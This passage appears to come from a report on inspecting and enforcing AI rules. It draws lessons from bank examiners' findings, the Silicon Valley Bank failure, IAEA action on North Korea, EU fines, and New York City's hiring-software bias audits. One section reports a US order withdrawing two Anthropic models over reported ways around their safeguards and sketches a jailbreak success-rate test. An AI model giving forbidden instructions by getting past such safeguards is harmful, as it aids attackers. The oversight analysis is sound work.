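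Even a good audit can be out of date within days. Brundage and colleagues want each finding to state the conditions under which it holds and to lapse automatically when those conditions change. For example, an auditor might write that a finding applies only to the model with a given fingerprint, running behind version 12 of the safety filter and used by no more than 500 employees. If the company installed version 13, it would have to stop citing the finding until someone repeated the relevant tests.

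## What happens after a finding

A company can act on an inspector's finding only if it knows what is wrong, what it has to achieve and by when. A second inspector must also be able to judge later whether the company has done it. American bank regulators have published detailed instructions for writing such findings.

### Writing a finding

The OCC's *Matters Requiring Attention* (2026), a manual for examiners, gives each "matter requiring attention" (MRA) five parts: the concern, its cause, its consequence, the corrective action, and management's commitment to carry it out. An MRA covers only one concern. If the bank broke a law, the examiner cites the provision and gives the dates, amounts and number of transactions. In its commitment, management names the people responsible and sets a time frame. A bank that can't make this commitment during the examination has 30 days to send it.

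Examiners must not write "we recommend" or "management should", because the bank might think the correction is optional. They state what the bank has to achieve and leave most of the method to its managers. The Federal Reserve's *Updated Statement of Supervisory Operating Principles* (Guynn and Williams, 2026) similarly tells examiners to write so that a typical bank employee can see both the deficiency and "what a non-deficient state would be".

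Suppose the university built the scoring system itself, which makes it the provider, and the logging duty now applies. An AI inspector could then write up the gap in the university's log in the same way.

| Part | What the inspector writes |
|---|---|
| Duty | Article 12 of the AI Act: a high-risk system must be able to record events automatically |
| Fact observed | On Tuesday 7 March 2028 the log went from entry 4,117 to entry 4,391. The 273 entries between them are missing, and nobody recorded an outage |
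| Evidence | A copy of that day's log, the outage register, and 273 scores in the admissions files that have no log entry |
| Cause | The disk was full, so the software numbered new entries but couldn't save them |
| Severity | High, because the university can't reconstruct how the system scored 273 applicants |
| Correction | The system must stop scoring whenever it can't write to the log |
| Deadline | 28 April 2028; the head of admissions software is responsible |
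| Test for closing | With a full disk, a test machine stops scoring. The live log then runs for 30 days without an unexplained gap |

The first half of the closing test shows that the repair deals with the known cause, and the second half checks for causes nobody has found yet. If gaps still occurred at random on one day in ten, a single day's log would be clean 90% of the time, but 30 days in a row would be clean only about 4% of the time.

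### From a rating to a court order

Examiners also rate the bank as a whole. Under a system called CAMELS, after the initials of its six components, they score capital, asset quality, management, earnings, liquidity and sensitivity to market risk from 1 (strong) to 5 (critically deficient). The overall rating isn't simply the average of the six scores. For the parent companies of the largest banks, the Federal Reserve uses three components and a scale from "Broadly Meets Expectations" down to "Deficient-2".

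If a bank doesn't correct a problem, the regulator can take stronger action. The OCC's *Bank Enforcement Actions and Related Matters* (2026) sets out the usual order of escalation.

| Step | When the OCC uses it | Public? | If the bank does nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervisory observation | For a weakness too small for an MRA | No | Examiners may not even track the response |
| MRA | For foreseeable material harm, actual material harm or a substantive violation of banking law | No | The OCC may take enforcement action |
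| Memorandum of understanding | When a bank has failed to correct an MRA in time | Usually not | The OCC may seek a formal order |
| Cease-and-desist order | For an unsafe or unsound practice, a substantive violation or a breach of an earlier order | Yes | Fines or a federal court case; a willful violation can cost the bank its independence through receivership |

The OCC can skip steps in an emergency. Otherwise, it aims to present a proposed enforcement action within 180 days of starting the examination that showed the need for one.

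Examiners check progress on an MRA every quarter. Before closing it, they confirm that the bank has made the correction and that the correction works. Reading a new policy would show only that the bank had made the correction. If the bank's internal auditors have checked the correction and have a satisfactory rating, examiners must rely substantially on them.

Once the correction has passed, examiners must close the MRA without waiting to see whether it lasts. The OCC and FDIC's *Unsafe or Unsound Practices, Matters Requiring Attention* (2026) explains that leaving repaired problems on the list inflates the count and distracts the board. If the problem returns within three years, examiners can issue a new MRA and mark it as a repeat.

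The complaint is fair, but the rule would probably exclude the 30-day half of the university's test for closing a finding. An AI regulator could avoid both problems by moving a repaired finding to a separate list with a date for a second check. The company's board would see that the company had made the repair, and the inspector would still look at the log again.

### Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank had 31 open findings when it failed on 10 March 2023, about three times as many as similar banks, according to the Federal Reserve's review that year. The oldest dated from June 2019. Examiners had found many weaknesses but were slow to act on the most important ones.

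| Weakness | What examiners saw | What they did | Position when the bank failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interest-rate risk | Deficiencies in the 2020, 2021 and 2022 examinations | First formal finding on 15 November 2022 | A planned downgrade was not final |
| Liquidity | Basic flaws in planning and stress tests in late 2021 | Six findings on 2 November 2021 | Still rated satisfactory |
| Board and risk management | Repeated weaknesses while the rating stayed satisfactory, from 2017 to 2021 | Three findings in May 2022; downgrade in August 2022 | A memorandum of understanding was still a draft |

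The bank had broken its own long-term limits on interest-rate risk on and off since 2017. Examiners raised the subject only in conversations and written advisories, which did not require the bank to act, until they issued their first formal finding in November 2022. Less than four months later, depositors withdrew more than $40 billion in a day, and managers expected them to withdraw another $100 billion the next day.

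The memorandum would have covered the board, risk management and liquidity, among other things. Officials worked on it for more than seven months and never delivered it. Several offices and California's bank regulator had to review the text, and the drafters also considered waiting for the results of further examinations.

Staff told the Federal Reserve's reviewers that they had felt pressure to reduce the burden on banks and to gather more evidence before criticizing one, though no written policy required this. In late 2021 the examiners considered rating the bank's governance "Deficient-1", but they and other officials decided they didn't have enough support, because an earlier team had rated the bank satisfactory only months before. That year, staff also told the bank to expect a memorandum on its information technology, then dropped the idea because they thought policymakers wouldn't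 pursue it.

The bank's growth made matters worse. It tripled in size between 2019 and 2021 and moved to the Federal Reserve's program for large banks, where a new team needed time to get to know it. Across the Federal Reserve System, supervisory staff fell 3% between 2016 and 2022 while bank assets grew 37%.

The Federal Reserve was reviewing its own work, under a new head of supervision who had reason to blame his predecessor's policies. It conceded that the effect of those policies is hard to measure. The dates are firmer evidence, and they show that the examiners knew of a weakness on interest rates. Their main failure in that area was to leave it in a form the bank could ignore.

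### A higher bar for findings

Since 2025, American regulators have made it harder for examiners to issue findings. The Federal Reserve adopted new principles in October 2025 and expanded them in April 2026. Under the version that Guynn and Williams describe, an examiner can issue an MRA on safety grounds only for a deficiency that has caused significant harm to the bank's finances or creates "a significant probability of significant harm". She must have enough evidence to make her estimates of probability and severity plausible.

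The principles also restrict how examiners gather and use evidence. Examiners need special approval for reviews that compare several of the largest banks. If a bank finds a deficiency itself and promptly starts to fix it, the examiner will normally make a nonbinding observation instead of issuing a matter requiring attention (MRA). Like examiners at the OCC, they rely on satisfactory internal audits and don't wait to see whether a correction lasts.

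In February 2026 the OCC began reviewing its outstanding MRAs to align them with the new emphasis, according to Bloomberg Law's *OCC Joins Fed Push to Trim Supervisory Red Flags Issued to Banks* (2026). The OCC's August manuals tell examiners to put material financial risks ahead of policies and documentation. Examiners now list minor violations of banking law in an appendix to the report and may not track whether the bank corrects them.

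The OCC has also changed its approach to banks that stay weak for years. Under an appendix to its 2023 enforcement manual, it could impose restrictions on banks with "persistent weaknesses", such as three years of poor management ratings (ABA Banking Journal, 2023). In the 2026 manual, that appendix covers procedures and time limits instead.

According to Fortune (2025), Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's head of supervision, argues that concentrating on material financial risks strengthens the banking system. An examiner who spends a week on missing paperwork has less time for the bond portfolio, and a board with 31 findings may not know which one could make the bank fail. The lighter treatment of self-reported problems also gives banks a reason to look for them.

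Opponents told the OCC and FDIC that weak policies are an early warning of losses, that banks would improve their financial results at the expense of controls, and that examiners would overlook risks one bank creates for others. The agencies replied that nobody had demonstrated the link between paperwork and later losses, and that the claimed link didn't match their experience. Examiners can still issue an MRA for a weak control, such as a severe cybersecurity flaw, if it could cause material harm.

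The failure of Silicon Valley Bank supports concentrating on financial risk, since interest rates and depositor withdrawals brought the bank down. But it is a poor reason to demand more evidence before a finding. Examiners had already seen the interest-rate problem and raised it informally, and the new principles encourage informal observations. The agencies maintain that the new standard would have allowed an MRA in 2022. Even if they are right, an examiner would still have had to persuade her superiors, and much of the delay arose at that step.

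Ignoring paperwork is even harder to justify in AI inspections than in bank examinations. A bank examiner who stops reading procedures can still monitor capital and deposits, but an AI inspector has no comparable figures, so a missing test record may be her only warning of a problem.

### When a country won't answer

Nuclear inspectors deal with governments that can refuse to cooperate and that no court can easily compel. They often begin with an anomaly, such as a broken seal or a measurement that doesn't fit the records. They ask the plant's staff for an explanation and measure again if necessary. If that doesn't settle the matter, the IAEA questions the government and can request a special inspection of other places.

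If that fails too, the agency's head reports to its Board of Governors, which represents 35 member states. The Board can find that the country has broken its safeguards agreement and report the breach to the UN Security Council, which can impose sanctions.

North Korea went through all these stages in less than a year:

- **May 1992:** It declared that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium, all in 1990. Inspectors' samples soon suggested that it had done so on several occasions.
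- **9 February 1993:** The IAEA requested a special inspection of two sites that appeared to hold undeclared nuclear waste. North Korea refused.
- **25 February:** The Board called on it to admit the inspectors and asked for a report within a month.
- **12 March:** North Korea announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty.
- **1 April:** The Board found it in non-compliance and referred the case to the Security Council.
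- **11 May:** The Council called on it to comply but imposed no sanctions.

The Council imposed sanctions over the nuclear program only in October 2006, days after North Korea tested its first bomb. The inspectors had asked the right question in time, but the governments that received their finding could not agree on a consequence strong enough to make North Korea answer it.

The Board also found that the agency couldn't verify that North Korea had not diverted plutonium to a weapon. It did not have to prove diversion, so North Korea couldn't escape a finding by keeping the inspectors out. Under a comparable EU rule for AI, a provider that refuses a request for information risks a fine for the refusal itself, as Stan notes.

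### How the EU can punish a model provider

Before the European Commission fines the provider of a general-purpose model, it must send the provider its preliminary findings. Under the Commission's July 2026 regulation, the provider has at least 21 days to reply, in no more than 50 pages plus evidence. The Commission can ignore anything that arrives late, but the provider can request an extension before the deadline passes.

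The provider can see the documents that the findings mention, with business secrets blacked out. Outside lawyers and experts named by the provider can normally read the other documents in the file without redactions, except for the Commission's internal papers. These lawyers and experts are not allowed to share the secrets with the provider. This lets the provider challenge evidence from a competitor without learning the competitor's methods.

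The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover, which would be €1.2 billion for a company with a turnover of €40 billion. For companies with a turnover below €500 million, the maximum is €15 million. The Commission normally has five years to impose a fine, counted from the violation or, if the violation continues, from the day it stops. Each formal step, such as a request for information, restarts the five years, but the total can't exceed ten years unless a court case suspends the period. An inspector should therefore copy evidence when she finds it, since the company may delete the original long before the case ends.

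The Commission can also act before it opens proceedings. If there is an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or other public interests that the AI Act protects, it can order interim measures, including keeping a model off the market. To do this, it needs a prima facie finding, meaning an initial conclusion, reached before a full investigation, that the evidence appears to show a violation. The AI Act separately lets it ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model.

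If the Commission finds no grounds for a fine, it closes the proceedings. It can reopen them if the provider breaks a binding commitment, if requested measures don't work, if the decision rested on misleading information, or if the model's risks change significantly. But the regulation doesn't specify how the Commission should check that a problem has been fixed. The Commission could add a closing test to each commitment. For example, a provider that had left its weights poorly protected might promise a new intrusion test by 1 June, and the Commission's staff would read the full report before closing the case.

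The Commission appears to have used only the mildest of these powers. It sent formal requests for information in August 2026, but no fine, interim measure or forced withdrawal under these rules seems to have become public by 5 December.

### Two models withdrawn without a published finding

The American government had already taken two models off the market through a much less open process. On 12 June the Commerce Department sent Anthropic an "is-informed letter", which tells one company that it needs an export license for a particular product. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the letter covered the Mythos and Fable models and applied to any foreign person, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic responded by disabling Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for everyone.

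The government did not publish the order. According to Anthropic, officials were concerned about reported ways around the models' safeguards (Just Security, *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*, 2026). Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the export-control bureau, later told a House committee that other agencies had not reviewed the decision and that the law didn't require them to (S&P Global, 2026).

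The department lifted the controls on 30 June. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that access returned the next day. The Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s advanced Mythos and Fable models* reports that Anthropic had added safeguards. But according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (2026), it was unclear which changes or assurances had persuaded officials.

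The public therefore knows about the order and its dates, but not what officials observed, how serious they thought it was, or what Anthropic had to show before the government lifted the order. Anthropic may have learned more in private. Other developers couldn't tell whether their own models had the same fault, and outsiders couldn't judge whether the order was justified or whether the government lifted it too soon.

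Officials had a plausible reason for some secrecy, because publishing a way around safeguards would help attackers. They may also have needed to act within hours. The EU's interim measures allow similar speed, but the Commission must base them on an apparent violation of the AI Act.

The Commerce Department could have published a short finding without revealing the method. The department might have reported that testers obtained forbidden instructions in 14 of 50 attempts, and that the controls would end once independent testers had failed in all of 299 new attempts. Under the sampling formula used earlier, those 299 failures would show with 95% confidence that such attempts succeed less than 1% of the time.

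## A complete case: New York City's bias audits of hiring software

Since July 2023, New York City has required many employers to have their hiring software tested for bias every year. Academic researchers, state auditors and some of the people who run the tests have examined how the law works, so outsiders can follow it from the wording of the requirement to the handling of complaints.

New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* covers software that scores, classifies or recommends job applicants, or employees seeking promotion. An employer may use the software only if an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year and the employer has published a summary of the results on its website. The employer must also tell applicants who live in the city about the software at least ten business days before using it. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces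 the law. Fines are at most $500 for a first violation and $1,500 for later ones, and each day of unlawful use counts as a separate violation.

### Who decides whether the law applies

The law covers tools that "substantially assist or replace discretionary decision making". Read broadly, this could include any score that a recruiter looks at. The rule that the department adopted in 2023 narrowed it to three situations:

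- the employer relies on the tool's output alone
- the output counts for more than any other factor
- the output overrules a conclusion that someone reached in another way

Suppose an employer chooses whom to hire by combining a software score (40%), an interview (35%) and experience (25%). The law applies because the score has the largest weight. If the employer changes the weights to 35% for the score and 40% for the interview, it no longer needs an audit, even though the software is the same and may favor the same people.

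Employers make this judgment themselves, and the rule doesn't require them to file their reasons anywhere. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) cites research that traces the definition partly to industry lobbying.

An inspector with access to the employer's records could test the employer's account by comparing applicants' scores with the decisions made about them. If the employer calls the score a minor factor, but none of the 400 applicants who scored below 60 got an interview, the score probably decided who went forward.

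### The impact ratio

The auditor has to compare how the tool treats men and women, different racial and ethnic groups, and combinations such as Asian women. For a tool that selects applicants, the main measure is:

impact ratio = group's selection rate / selection rate of the most selected group

If the tool selects 200 of 500 applicants in one group and 90 of 300 in another, the selection rates are 40% and 30%. The second group's impact ratio is 0.30 / 0.40 = 0.75.

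American federal agencies generally regard a ratio below 0.8 as evidence that a selection method disadvantages a group. This "four-fifths rule" is a rule of thumb, not the legal test for discrimination. Local Law 144 doesn't adopt it or set any other pass mark, and one of the city's worked examples includes a ratio of 0.33 for Asian women. An employer with a ratio of 0.75 can publish the figure and keep using the software, although it might be breaking other discrimination laws.

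The ratio also doesn't show how much data it is based on. If the software treated both groups alike, a gap as large as the one between 200 of 500 and 90 of 300 would arise by chance less than 1% of the time. With 20 of 50 and 9 of 30, the ratio would still be 0.75, but a gap that large would arise by chance more than a third of the time. The rule's required calculations don't include a test of whether chance could explain the gap.

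In another of the city's examples, a tool selects 7 of 17 Native American women, which gives a ratio of 0.79. One more selection would have raised it to 0.90. Because ratios based on so few people are unreliable, the auditor may leave out the ratio for any group that makes up less than 2% of the data. The published summary must still give that group's size and selection rate, so readers can calculate the missing ratio but should treat it with caution.

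### How a tool can look fairer than it is

The city's example of a bias audit uses data that a software vendor collected from several employers. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026) objects that the example appears to merge all the data, which blurs differences between jobs and even between employers. In a hypothetical case, the same tool screens applicants for two jobs.

| | Group A selected | Group B selected | Impact ratio for group B |
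|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse job | 120 of 200 (60%) | 135 of 300 (45%) | 0.75 |
| Office job | 60 of 300 (20%) | 30 of 200 (15%) | 0.75 |
| Both jobs together | 180 of 500 (36%) | 165 of 500 (33%) | 0.92 |

Group B is selected at a lower rate for both jobs, but the combined ratio looks good because more of its members applied for the job that was easier to get. An auditor who reported only the last row would have followed the city's example.

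Audits of tools that give scores have a different problem, which is that they can miss unequal interview rates. The auditor calculates the share of each group that scored above the median, the middle score of all applicants, and divides the lower share by the higher. If two groups of 500 each have 250 people above the median, the ratio is 1.00. But if the employer interviews only the top 100 applicants, and 70 come from one group and 30 from the other, the interview rates are 14% and 6%, a ratio of 0.43.

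Many applicants also don't state their sex or race. The auditor has to report how many people this affects but leaves them out of the calculation. Suppose a tool selects 200 of 400 men and 180 of 400 women, for a ratio of 0.90, and the audit leaves out another 200 people. If the tool selected 60 of 100 men and 20 of 100 women in that group, the true ratio would be 0.77. Gerchick and colleagues found that missing data of this kind could often hide a result below 0.8. An auditor can't know the true split, but she could publish the worst plausible ratio beside the reported one.

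### 391 employers and 18 audits

*Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) describes how 155 Cornell University students searched in the fall of 2023 for the documents that the law requires. They checked each employer's website and its pages on two job sites, spending up to 30 minutes per employer, as a determined applicant might. Across 391 employers, they found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in the city, 14 had posted an audit and 12 a notice.

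The about 95% of these employers without a posted audit were not necessarily breaking the law. An employer may not use hiring software, or may have decided that its software isn't covered. It may never have heard of the law, or may have had an audit done but not published the result. Some of these explanations are lawful and others aren't, but the employer's website looks the same in every case. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance". They could count the employers that had posted an audit, but couldn't tell how many of the others were required to post one.

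The researchers also wrote to the employers. Of the 26 that replied, 23 said the law didn't apply to them. Two sent audits that the search had missed, so some of the missing documents existed but were hard to find. One said it had chosen not to use its tools for jobs in New York City. Most companies in the sample were ones that hire Cornell graduates. The students didn't submit applications, so they couldn't see notices sent only to applicants.

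The published results looked good. Of 386 impact ratios, only nine were below 0.8. Another fifth were missing because the groups were too small, and most of the missing ratios were for Indigenous people.

There is reason to doubt that the tools were really that fair. Several auditors said in interviews that clients had paid for an audit of a covered tool and then declined to publish the audit. Some also believed that many tools on the market, perhaps most, have ratios below 0.8. One employer had posted a report with two ratios below 0.8 and removed it before the students began their search.

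An employer has a financial reason to hide a bad result. Under the city's law, a year of daily violations could in theory cost $547,500. Publishing a ratio of 0.6 could help rejected applicants bring a discrimination case that costs far more. Wright and colleagues suggest that lawyers may therefore advise some clients that breaking the city's law is the smaller risk.

Gerchick and colleagues later spent hundreds of hours collecting every audit they could find up to early November 2024. They found 116 audits in 44 reports, covering about 2% of the Fortune 500 companies. The city kept no public collection, and employers and auditors often posted each new report at the same web address as the old one, which erased the previous year's results. The law requires an employer to publish only its most recent audit, so an inspector who visits the page today may be unable to tell whether the ratios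 have improved or whether the employer skipped a year.

### What the auditors could see

Groves, Metcalf and colleagues interviewed 16 experts and practitioners for *Auditing Work* (2024) and concluded that the law had failed to create an effective auditing regime. Auditors struggled to get the data they needed. Most employers rent their hiring software from a vendor, so neither the employer nor its auditor usually has access to the software's inner workings or training data.

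*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) points out that the law doesn't specify how the auditor should access the software, what evidence to collect or how to interpret it. So although the law sets the formula, it leaves out much of what would make an audit repeatable. If one auditor uses a single employer's data and another pools data from ten, their ratios for the same tool could differ widely.

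The rule bars auditors who helped develop the tool or who have a financial interest in the employer or vendor, but the client still chooses and pays the auditor. In *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025) describe their auditing firm's attempt to automate the required calculations. The problems they met included the reliability of the data and the coverage of demographic groups, neither of which a correct formula can solve.

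### One problem or seventeen

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits state and local government, published an audit of the city's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025. The Comptroller called the enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

The city relied mainly on complaints, so the state's auditors tested the complaint line by calling the city's 311 number and trying to report problems with hiring software. Three-quarters of the calls never reached the department. *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, by Timko and Schmidt, adds that one caller was told to complain to the employer supposedly breaking the law. Timko and Schmidt's firm sells bias audits and would benefit from stricter enforcement, but their account agrees with DLA Piper's on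 the main findings.

The state's auditors then repeated the department's review. City staff had checked the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem. For the same companies, the state's auditors found at least 17 potential violations, involving the quality of the audits, the bias auditors' independence, the data and methods, and how the companies had posted the results. City staff had not used the department's "Enforcement Workbook" or consulted the city's technology office. Although the 17 violations are only potential, the difference is too large to be explained by a few borderline cases.

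The choice of companies was a more basic weakness. The department took the 32 from lists of companies with published audits, compiled by Cornell researchers and the American Civil Liberties Union. It could therefore find bad audits, but not employers that had published none.

The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread violations and that limited resources had led it to rely on complaints. The first point is weak because applicants often can't tell whether software scored them, and most of the test complaints were misrouted. The number of complaints is therefore a poor measure of how many employers broke the law.

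The second point is more reasonable, since looking into how an employer uses its software takes time and expertise. But a first search doesn't take long. The Cornell students each searched at most four employers, so together they spent no more than about 310 hours, or eight weeks of full-time work for one person.

The department accepted 10 of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised clearer instructions for complaints, better tracking, stricter reviews of bias audits, and interviews and demonstrations of the software. It refused to study why it received so few complaints, to set up a process for finding violations without them, or to investigate all the potential violations the state's auditors had identified.

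Wright and colleagues wrote that the law gives the department no power to look for violations on its own initiative, while the Comptroller's auditors concluded that it does. Either way, the department wouldn't need any special power to look at the careers page on a company's website.

### Where each failure arose

| Step | What went wrong | Cheap change that would have exposed it |
|---|---|---|
| Legal duty | An employer can publish a low ratio and do nothing about it | A written explanation for every ratio below 0.8 |
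| Regulation | Employers decide privately whether the law covers them | A line on the careers page saying whether the law applies to the employer's software, and why |
| Technical standard (here part of the rule) | Merged data can hide differences between jobs | A separate ratio for each job with enough applicants |
| Evidence | Audits stay unpublished, or new ones replace them | A dated copy of each finished audit, sent to the city by the auditor |
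| Check | Complaints don't reach the department | Three test calls a month |
| Check | The city reviewed only companies that had published audits | A random sample of employers advertising jobs in the city |
| Finding | Reviewers missed potential violations | A second reviewer for five of the 32 companies |
| Consequence | Nobody followed up on corrections or tracked when audits expired | A list of audit dates and promised corrections, with a date for checking each |

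The test calls would have been the cheapest of these. If three in four calls are misrouted, three test calls have about a 98% chance of revealing the fault. A second reviewer who reread the audits of five companies chosen at random would have had about a 79% chance of picking at least one with a potential violation, even if all 17 potential violations came from just eight companies.

Requiring a line on the careers page would do the most to solve the problem of null compliance. At present, an employer that wrongly decides it isn't covered says nothing, so an inspector has no statement to check. If the employer had to write "We use software to rank applicants, but the interview counts for more", an inspector could ask for the records and check whether that was true.

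Wright and colleagues would go further and cover any tool that turns applicants' data into a score or ranking, however the employer claims to use it. That would remove the employer's discretion but also require audits from companies that barely look at the score. A public statement would cost much less than an audit and would show how many such companies there are.

Employers would probably resist sending every audit to the city, because rejected applicants might obtain the unfavorable ones and use them in lawsuits. The city could start by asking auditors only how many audits they had finished. If they reported 200 and the public could find 60, the city would know to look for the other 140, though some might cover tools that employers had stopped using.

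### What changed in 2026

The department has since gained a new commissioner, Sam Levine, who previously ran consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), a law firm's warning to its clients, reports that Mayor Zohran Mamdani has given the department more money and staff, and that it now has a Research and Analytics Division. The firm advises companies to inventory their hiring tools. In October the City Council held a hearing on AI, and The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* reports that Levine's strategy emphasizes enforcing existing laws. New York City's *Local Law 25 of 2026* requires a study of how automated hiring tools and other algorithms affect employees.

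These changes weaken the department's argument about resources. It isn't yet clear that the department will use the new staff on bias audits, since many of the initiatives WilmerHale describes concern prices, fees and subscriptions. The new division could start with little effort by using the code that Gerchick and colleagues published for extracting results from audit reports. It could then recalculate the ratios and list the audits that are more than a year old.

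Of the promised repairs, the one to the complaint line is the easiest to verify, because the state's auditors can repeat their calls and count how many now reach the department.
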